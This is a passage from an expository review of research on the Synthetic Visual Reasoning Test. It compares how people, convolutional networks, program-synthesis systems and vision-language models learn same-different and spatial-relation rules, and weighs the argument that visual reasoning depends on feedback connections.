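The brief display may have increased this difference. The shapes disappeared after 30 milliseconds, so participants had to compare them from memory, whereas an SVRT image stays on the screen. A stronger test would disrupt feedback and measure whether accuracy fell more on the sameness task than on the spatial one.

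The experiment partly answers whether people would still do well if they saw each image only briefly, a question left open in 2011. They can compare two shapes after a very short display, at least when they already know the rule. The procedure adjusted the difficulty to produce 80% accuracy, so that figure does not measure their ability.

Alamia and colleagues also trained small convolutional networks on the two tasks, using 1,000 images made from 30 hexominoes. On five unseen hexominoes, the networks applied the spatial rule but were at chance on sameness, while a Siamese network succeeded on both old and new shapes. This is weak evidence that sameness requires separate objects, because 30 shapes are few enough for a network to learn the specific pairs instead of the relation, as with Baker and colleagues' contours. The Siamese network also had more built-in help than the 2018 one, because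 it subtracted one shape's features from the other's before the final classification.

### How people find the rules

Participants in the EEG experiment knew which relation to judge, but people taking the SVRT have to discover it, which requires comparing images with one another as well as shapes within an image. Lee, Lu and Holyoak (2023) studied how people discover the relation in *Human Relational Concept Learning on the Synthetic Visual Reasoning Test*.

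The participants were students at the University of California, Los Angeles, 64 in one experiment and 125 in another. As in the 2011 study, earlier images stayed on the screen, and participants passed a problem by giving seven correct answers in a row. In these experiments, they had to do so within 34 images.

Some participants saw the earlier images sorted into two groups by category, as in the 2011 experiment. The others saw them in the order in which they had appeared. A blue or red border marked each image's category, so both displays contained the same information.

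Lee and colleagues expected the sorted display to help if people learn by analogical mapping, which means matching the parts of one example to the parts of another by role. For example, a person might match the enclosed shape in one image to the enclosed shape in the next and notice that both images show one shape inside another. Holding several examples in mind at once takes a lot of working memory, and sorting the images should reduce the amount needed.

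The table shows the average number of images before the final run of seven, with failed problems counted as 34.

| Experiment | Order of problems | Earlier images | Images needed | Problems failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 easy, then 10 hard | Sorted | 8.6 | 11% |
| 1 | 13 easy, then 10 hard | Unsorted | 12.2 | 23% |
| 2 | Easiest to hardest | Sorted | 9.7 | 14% |
| 2 | Easiest to hardest | Unsorted | 12.7 | 25% |
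| 2 | Random | Sorted | 14.7 | 30% |
| 2 | Random | Unsorted | 13.0 | 26% |

Sorting the images helped when the easier problems came first, but made no significant difference when the order was random. Lee and colleagues suggested that people who face hard problems early give up comparing examples and switch to a less efficient strategy.

A follow-up casts doubt on that explanation. Lee, Holyoak and Lu (2025), in *Enhancing Visuospatial Mapping in Relational Category Learning*, found that sorted displays also helped 136 students who got the problems in random order. About half of them saw the earlier images in colour, but the colouring did not significantly change the benefit of sorting.

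The colours were meant to show which shapes had corresponding roles. They helped on six problems (6, 9, 12, 16, 17 and 18) where the researchers judged, after collecting the data, that the colours marked the roles clearly. In a third experiment, where the problems went from easy to hard, the colours did not help on these six, and randomly assigned colours slowed learning. Together, the experiments suggest that people learn partly by comparing images, but neither paper shows that they use analogical mapping in particular.

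### Which rules were hard

Lee and colleagues used the 2011 results to divide the problems into 13 easy ones and 10 hard ones, and their experiments supported this division. In the first experiment, students needed an average of 7.1 images on the easy problems and failed 9.5% of them, compared with 13.8 images and 24% on the hard ones. Students always did the hard problems second, so fatigue could have increased the difference and practice could have reduced it.

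The 2023 paper does not rank the problems by the students' own results, so it confirms the broad division but not the order within each group. Using the 2011 data, it identifies problem 11, where two shapes touch, as the easiest and problem 6, which has two pairs of shapes at equal distances, as the hardest. The 2025 paper says the 2011 averages range from 2.4 to 9.3 images across problems, but this understates the difficulty of problem 6, where the people who passed needed an average of 16.6 images.

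Overall performance changed more. Students who saw sorted images and problems in a random order, the closest match to the 2011 procedure, failed 30% of the problems, compared with 14% in 2011. Counting failures as 34 images would raise the 2011 average to about 9.5, still well below this group's 14.7. Both samples were mainly young adults at American universities, and the limits of 34 and 35 images were almost the same. The difference might come from motivation or display details, but neither study provides enough evidence to tell.

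Human scores on the SVRT therefore depend on the test conditions, as do exact comparisons with networks. In the first experiment, just rearranging the earlier images cut the failure rate by about half. People still learn from far fewer labelled images than the convolutional networks described so far.

### Four objections to the feedback argument

Funke and colleagues argue that the 2018 experiments are not evidence that visual reasoning depends on feedback. They make four objections.

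1. **Nobody knows how hard sameness is for people to learn from scratch.** Adults have looked at objects all their lives before they take the test. Same-different rules may once have been harder for them to learn too, and their performance as adults would no longer show it.

2. **A difference in learning need not come from a difference in mechanism.** Brains and networks differ in many ways besides feedback. People move their eyes and see most sharply at the centre of their gaze, for example, and brains may learn by different methods from those used to train networks. Any of these differences could affect how quickly a system learns a rule.

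3. **Small changes to a network can make a task much easier to learn.** Funke and colleagues mention depth and width. The effects of input normalisation and meta-learning, described earlier, support the same point. A network's failure under one training procedure is therefore weak evidence about feedforward networks in general.

4. **A mechanism that is enough for a task may not be necessary for it.** The Siamese network shows that separating the objects is one way to learn sameness, but there may be others. Funke and colleagues give a similar example involving a visual illusion in which a still picture of coiled snakes seems to rotate. An artificial network reproduced the illusion without the small eye movements or blinks that people need to experience it.

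Their fine-tuned ResNet-50 supports the fourth objection. It has no feedback connections but scored at least 93% on every SVRT problem, so feedback is not necessary for high accuracy on new images from the SVRT generator. People may still use feedback to solve these problems, and Funke and colleagues say their result might not hold for other visual reasoning tasks.

### Turning feedback into extra layers

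Feedback is also hard to separate from feedforward processing in principle. Funke and colleagues point out that a feedforward network can reproduce any recurrent network that runs for a finite number of steps. Suppose a recurrent network receives an image x and updates its internal state h three times:

h₁ = f(Ux)

h₂ = f(Wh₁ + Ux)

h₃ = f(Wh₂ + Ux)

The weights U and W are the same at every step. A feedforward network can perform the same calculation with three layers, one for each step, if the later layers also receive the image. Researchers call this unrolling. The two networks give identical answers, so a feedforward network can solve any task that a recurrent network can solve in a fixed number of steps.

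The two networks differ in the resources they use. If h contains 1,000 numbers, W contains a million weights, however many steps the recurrent network takes. A ten-layer feedforward network that learns separate weights for each of its nine transitions between layers needs nine million. A recurrent network can also take more steps for a difficult image, whereas the unrolled version has a fixed number of layers.

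### The reply from efficiency

Defenders of the feedback argument can therefore accept that feedforward networks can judge sameness and still argue that feedback makes it easier to learn. Kim and colleagues make both this claim and a stronger one. They describe feedforward networks as unable to learn visual relations "efficiently and robustly", but also suggest that such problems quickly exceed what these networks can represent. The ResNet-50 result refutes the stronger claim for the SVRT but leaves the weaker one open.

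People usually find a same-different or spatial-relation rule within about 20 images. After training on 1,000 images, the same ResNet-50 was still much less accurate on same-different problems than on spatial-relation ones. People may need so few images because they reuse one procedure for comparing shapes and don't have to learn the comparison again for each arrangement.

Funke and colleagues reply that a human visual system trained from scratch might show the same gap between the two kinds of problem. They also note that a network's accuracy after a small amount of training depends heavily on other choices, such as the optimisation method.

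The ducklings had just hatched, which partly answers the point about experience. But their brains may have evolved to detect sameness, and the result does not show whether they used feedback to do it.

Researchers can control experience more easily in artificial networks. In the experiments described earlier, adding self-attention to a ResNet-50 made it more accurate on same-different problems when training sets were small. The network still used a single feedforward pass, so attention can improve sample efficiency without feedback. The recurrent model GAMR was more accurate still, but it also had a different encoder, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of recurrence.

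Separating the objects may not fully explain human efficiency either. In *Few-Shot Learning of Visual Compositional Concepts through Probabilistic Schema Induction*, Lee, Webb and colleagues gave a model the separated objects and their relations, so it only had to find the rule. On problems that depend on a single relation between two shapes, its accuracy differed from people's by about 5 percentage points. A version that used image patches from a pretrained vision transformer, without separated objects or stated relations, differed by about 7 points. On problems that require comparing relations, such as two distances, neither version matched people well.

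A direct test of the efficiency claim would compare a recurrent network with an unrolled version that learns separate weights for each layer, using the same pretraining and the same small training sets. In the closest experiment so far, by Messina and colleagues, CorNet-S became less accurate on problem 21 without its recurrent connections. But removing them also removed processing steps, and the training set was very large, so the result is weak evidence about learning from a few examples.

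## Learning the rules from a few examples

Most of the networks described so far trained on at least 500 labelled images per problem, while people usually find a rule within about 20. Some researchers have tested systems that learn from ten images or fewer. All of these systems had a head start, such as a program that had already picked out the shapes, so their scores depend partly on how much of the task was left to learn.

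### Finding a program that draws the examples

*Unsupervised Learning by Program Synthesis* (Ellis, Solar-Lezama and Tenenbaum, 2015) describes a system that looks for the shortest program able to draw all the examples of a category. The program encodes what the images have in common once, and each image has its own list of inputs for whatever differs between them.

The search does not use pixels directly. A parser first turns each image into a short description, which contains:

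- the position, scale and identity number of each shape;
- any pairs in which one shape contains the other;
- any pairs that touch.

Shapes with the same outline have the same identity number, even if one is larger.

The programs steer a "turtle", a pen that moves around the image. Its commands include jumping to a position, moving a given distance at a given angle, and drawing a shape at a given scale. One program in the paper draws a shape, moves forward and draws a resized copy, then moves the same distance in the same direction and draws another copy of that size. With different inputs, it can draw any image of three such shapes evenly spaced on a line.

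The system compares programs by their total description length. For a program f, parsed images x₁, …, x_N and inputs I₁, …, I_N, this is

−log P(f) − Σ (log P(xᵢ | f(Iᵢ)) + log P(Iᵢ)).

The first term is the length of the program. The terms inside the sum measure how badly the program's drawings fit the parsed images and how long its inputs are. The fit allows each coordinate to be off by up to 3 pixels because the parser is imperfect. A general-purpose constraint solver finds any program that can draw the examples, then keeps looking for one with a lower total until it cannot find one.

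To classify a new image t, the system finds the shortest description l(E₁) of the examples from category 1 and the shortest description l(E₂) of those from category 2. It then adds t to each set in turn and chooses category 1 if

l(E₁ ∪ {t}) − l(E₁) < l(E₂ ∪ {t}) − l(E₂).

In other words, the image goes into the category where it adds less to the description.

### Problem 1 step by step

Suppose the system has three examples from each category of a simplified version of problem 1. In category 1, the two shapes always have the same identity number, so a program can take one shape as input and draw it twice. In category 2, the numbers differ, so a program needs two shapes as input.

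Let s be the cost of specifying a shape and c the cost of an image's other inputs, such as position and distance. If the two programs have lengths p₁ and p₂, and every drawing fits equally well, then

l(E₁) = p₁ + 3(c + s)

l(E₂) = p₂ + 3(c + 2s).

A new image with two identical shapes has a score of c + s in category 1 and c + 2s in category 2, so the system correctly assigns it to category 1, where the score is lower.

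An image with two different shapes adds c + 2s to the total in category 2. The one-shape program cannot draw it, so category 1 would have to switch to the two-shape program for all four images, which would add p₂ − p₁ + c + 5s. The two programs are about equally long, so category 2 adds less, and the system again classifies the image correctly.

The parser compares the outlines before the search begins and records the result in the identity numbers, so the search only has to find that these numbers always match in one category. GoogLeNet failed to learn this comparison of outlines in 2016.

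### How many problems the programs solved

Ellis and colleagues gave their system three examples from each category and tested it on one new image, repeating this 20 times per problem. They report that the system had the highest average accuracy of the methods they compared, solved the most problems at 90% accuracy or better, and agreed most closely with the human results. The other methods included a convolutional network trained on 2,000 images and the 2011 boosting program trained on 10,000.

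The claim about average accuracy is less secure than the others. A NeurIPS reviewer of the submitted version of *Unsupervised Learning by Program Synthesis* read the averages from a graph as 78% for program synthesis and 75% for boosting. But Bohn and colleagues put the best 2011 results at 81% on same-different problems and 88% on spatial-relation problems, or about 85% overall. If the reviewer's reading is right, program synthesis did not beat the best 2011 results on average. Ellis and colleagues replied that their system had learned from six images instead of 10,000, an advantage that holds whichever average is correct.

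*Program synthesis performance constrained by non-linear spatial relations* (2019), by Lu Yihe and colleagues, repeated the experiment. The system reached about 90% accuracy on 12 of the 23 problems. When the researchers corrected errors in the parsed images, the number rose to 16, so these errors had caused at least four of the failures.

The 90% threshold is stricter than the test people took. Ellis and colleagues chose it because a learner with about 90% accuracy has an even chance of classifying seven images in a row correctly. But people could complete that run anywhere within 35 images, so a learner with 90% accuracy would almost always pass, and one with only 67% accuracy would have an even chance. In a similar calculation, Lu Yihe and colleagues convert 89.7% accuracy to a 99.3% chance of passing.

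### Rules the programs could not express

Even with corrected parses, the system failed on problems 6, 12 and 17, which all require comparing distances between shapes. The parser provides each shape's coordinates but not the distances. For shapes at (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂), the distance is

√((x₁ − x₂)² + (y₁ − y₂)²),

which is not a linear function of the coordinates and is therefore awkward for the solver.

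Adding the distances to the parser's output would create another difficulty, because the number of possible comparisons grows quickly with the number of shapes. An image with k shapes has k(k − 1)/2 distances, which means 6 for four shapes and 15 for six. Comparing every distance with every other takes 15 comparisons for four shapes and 105 for six. According to *Program synthesis performance constrained by non-linear spatial relations*, symbolic search scales poorly with this kind of growth, and the information available in the parse limits what the system can learn.

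Ellis and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap. Their programs cannot rotate shapes, which problem 21 requires. A person who had never thought about rotation could still notice that one outline was a rotated copy of the other, but this system can use only the relations its designers built into the parser and drawing commands.

### A filter that brings out repeated shapes

Bohn and colleagues gave neural networks more limited help by replacing each image with a filtered version of its Fourier amplitudes, which made problem 1 easy to learn from ten labelled images. They borrowed the idea from research on visual saliency, which predicts where people will look. Repeated patterns produce peaks in an image's Fourier amplitudes, and smoothing these peaks removes part of the pattern while leaving unique shapes mostly intact.

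The main filter removes isolated peaks by replacing each amplitude with a low value from its neighbourhood, usually the 10th percentile. The neighbourhood is a square whose sides are a fifth of the image's width.

The table shows the range of average accuracies for four learning methods, each trained on ten images per problem. Bohn and colleagues count problems 6 and 17 as spatial.

| Input | Same-different problems | Spatial-relation problems |
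|---|---|---|
| Original image | 49.6% to 50.7% | 49.3% to 56.5% |
| Fourier amplitudes | 60.5% to 66.6% | 55.2% to 62.9% |
| Filtered Fourier amplitudes | 70.1% to 79.1% | 53.4% to 56.2% |

The filter improved accuracy on same-different problems by about 10 to 17 percentage points over the unfiltered amplitudes. On spatial-relation problems, three of the four methods did worse with it. This is to be expected, since the filter brings out repetition, which is little help in judging whether one shape lies inside another.

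The benefit was also uneven among the same-different problems. The best method scored more than 94% on problems 1, 5, 15, 16 and 22, but only 61% on problem 7. Both categories of problem 7 contain repeated shapes, so detecting repetition is not enough to tell them apart. Accuracy also stayed near chance on altered copies.

The figure of ten labelled images includes only those used to train the networks' weights. Bohn and colleagues also tuned the settings of the networks and the filter on the same-different problems, using 1,000 labelled validation images for each problem.

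### How much of the task was left

Ellis and colleagues tried to measure the parser's contribution by training a boosting classifier on simple counts from the same parses, such as the number of distinct shapes and the number of shapes that touch. The classifier did worse than program synthesis, so the search for programs helped. But the counts left out the positions of the shapes, and without those no classifier could learn that three shapes must lie on a line. A classifier that also had the coordinates would have been a better control.

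The 2025 model from Lee and colleagues has a bigger head start than Ellis's. Ellis's parser worked from pixels and sometimes made mistakes, whereas this model gets its shapes and relations directly from the SVRT generator. For each pair of shapes, it receives seven numbers for containment, contact, distance, sameness of shape, sameness of size and two kinds of mirroring. Lee and colleagues added some random noise to these numbers.

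The model matches shapes that play similar roles in different examples and averages them into a typical pattern for each category. It then assigns a new image to the category whose pattern it fits better. As it learns, it can give more weight to relations that distinguish the categories.

On problems that depend on a single relation, the model was most accurate when it compared only relations, and it performed at chance when it compared only the appearance of the shapes. The numbers supplied to the model often contain the answer to these problems. Problem 4 depends on the number for containment and problem 1 on the number for sameness of shape, so the model only has to learn which number matters.

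This explains why the model came close to human accuracy on these problems but not on those that compare one relation with another. None of the seven numbers indicates whether two distances are equal. Lee and colleagues' model and Ellis's programs learn in very different ways, but both have trouble comparing distances, and the missing information is a likely reason in both cases.

However, a system can sometimes do without a parser. Lee and colleagues also tested a simple method based on DINOv2, a vision transformer pretrained on a large collection of images. DINOv2 summarises each image as a single list of numbers. The method averages these lists for each category and chooses the category whose average is more similar to the new image's list. On single-relation problems, its accuracy differed from people's by about 8 percentage points, compared with about 5 for the full model. DINOv2 had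 apparently learned something about how shapes relate to one another during pretraining, without labels for those relations.

### Vision-language models

Vision-language models receive the images themselves, so they have to find the shapes, detect the relations and work out the rule. Pretraining on enormous amounts of text and images gives them a head start. *Evaluating Compositional Scene Understanding in Multimodal Generative Models* (Fu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested five of them on the SVRT: OpenAI's GPT-4V and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and two open models, Qwen2-VL-72B and InternVL2.5-38B.

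Each model saw one to nine labelled images from a problem and then classified a new one. The researchers ran ten tests for every combination of problem and number of examples, or 23 × 9 × 10 = 2,070 tests per model. They generated new images for every test, so the models could not have seen them in training. GPT-4V did about equally well when the researchers swapped the two category labels.

All five models scored significantly below people, whose results came from the 2023 experiments by Lee, Lu and Holyoak. The gap was smallest for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and largest for Qwen2-VL-72B. People in those experiments stopped after seven correct answers in a row, so some never saw an eighth or ninth image. Fu and colleagues assumed they would have answered correctly on the images they didn't see, which may slightly overstate human accuracy.

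Fu and colleagues also estimated how accuracy changed with the number of examples and the number of shapes in each image. The table shows these estimates converted to changes in the odds of a correct answer (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong).

| | Each extra labelled image | Each extra shape |
|---|---|---|
| People | +19% | −12% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +10% | −11% |
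| GPT-4o | +9% | −15% |
| GPT-4V | +8% | −16% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | +5% | −15% |
| InternVL2.5-38B | +4% | −17% |

All the models learned something from additional examples, but people learned more from each one.

#### Testing GPT-4 the way people took the test

In a second experiment, GPT-4V and GPT-4o classified one image at a time, with the same feedback and passing standard as the people in the 2023 experiments. By the ninth trial, at least half of the human attempts had succeeded, compared with 13% for GPT-4o and 8.7% for GPT-4V. These percentages correspond to three and two of the 23 problems, which suggests that each model tried each problem only once.

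The models worked under conditions close to the human ones, but they had access to only the previous nine classifications, while people could look back at every earlier image. This difference would matter most on hard problems, where people often needed more than nine examples.

### Too many objects, or too many relations?

With six shapes in the image, four of the five models did not score significantly differently from chance. Only three SVRT problems have six shapes (7, 16 and 18), so each model answered 270 such questions. The reported test statistics imply that those four models scored within four percentage points of 50%, and that Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 157 right, or 58%, which is reliably but only slightly better than guessing.

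Fu and colleagues suggest that the main obstacle is parsing scenes with many objects, not reasoning about relations. They give several reasons:

- Vision-language models also make mistakes when they count objects or describe crowded scenes, and neither task requires comparing relations.
- In earlier research by Campbell and colleagues, such models solved visual analogies when each object came separately, but not reliably when all the objects were in one image.
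- Language models do better on analogy problems in text, where nobody has to find the objects first.
- Asking GPT-4V and GPT-4o to describe the images or think about the relations before answering made no clear difference on the SVRT. If reasoning were the weak point, this might have helped.

The explanation is plausible and fits the other results in this section, since systems given the shapes ready-made learned many rules from a few examples. But the SVRT results are weak evidence for it because the number of shapes changes along with the rule. Problem 7 was one of the two hardest problems for ResNets, and nearly half of the people in the 2011 experiment failed problem 16, so the models might have failed on these rules even with fewer shapes.

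Extra shapes also made the task harder for people. Each added shape lowered the odds of a correct answer by about as much for people as for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and by only slightly more for the other models. The comparison is not exact, because the models started closer to chance and their accuracy had less room to fall. Still, it does not show that extra shapes are especially hard for vision-language models.

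A better experiment would keep the rule fixed and change only the number of shapes, as Kim and colleagues did with PSVRT. Another would give the same model each SVRT problem twice, once as images and once as a written list of shapes and positions like the one Ellis's parser produces. If the model solved the written version but failed on the images, its difficulty would be in parsing the images.

### One model for several kinds of puzzle

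Another approach is to train a single model on one type of visual puzzle and see whether it can solve others. Shi, Li and Xue (2025), in *Beyond Task-Specific Reasoning*, trained a model on two large collections of puzzles in the style of Raven's Progressive Matrices. The model learns to estimate how likely an image x is, given the other images in a panel. In a matrix puzzle, it chooses the candidate answer with the highest probability. In an SVRT problem, it places the new image in the left or right panel, depending on which of

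P(x | left panel) and P(x | right panel)

is greater. The same model can therefore attempt both kinds of puzzle without further training.

It scored 52.8% on the SVRT, where guessing gives 50%. With only 253 problems, that difference could be due to chance. GPT-4o scored 64.2% on the same problems, which is well above chance, but it still got more than a third of them wrong.

The model could handle the format of the task. It scored 84.6% on another set of two-panel problems, which Shi and colleagues made from the shapes and rules of its training puzzles, but it failed when the shapes and rules were also new. GPT-4o did better on the problems with new shapes and rules than on those made from matrix puzzles, where it scored only 40.8%. Shi and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o may be better at recognising unfamiliar concepts, but they note that it is difficult to tell whether its training included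 similar ones.

### Newer models

The vision-language models in these experiments date from 2024 or earlier. There appear to be no published SVRT results for the frontier models of 2026, and the older scores do not predict how those models would do.
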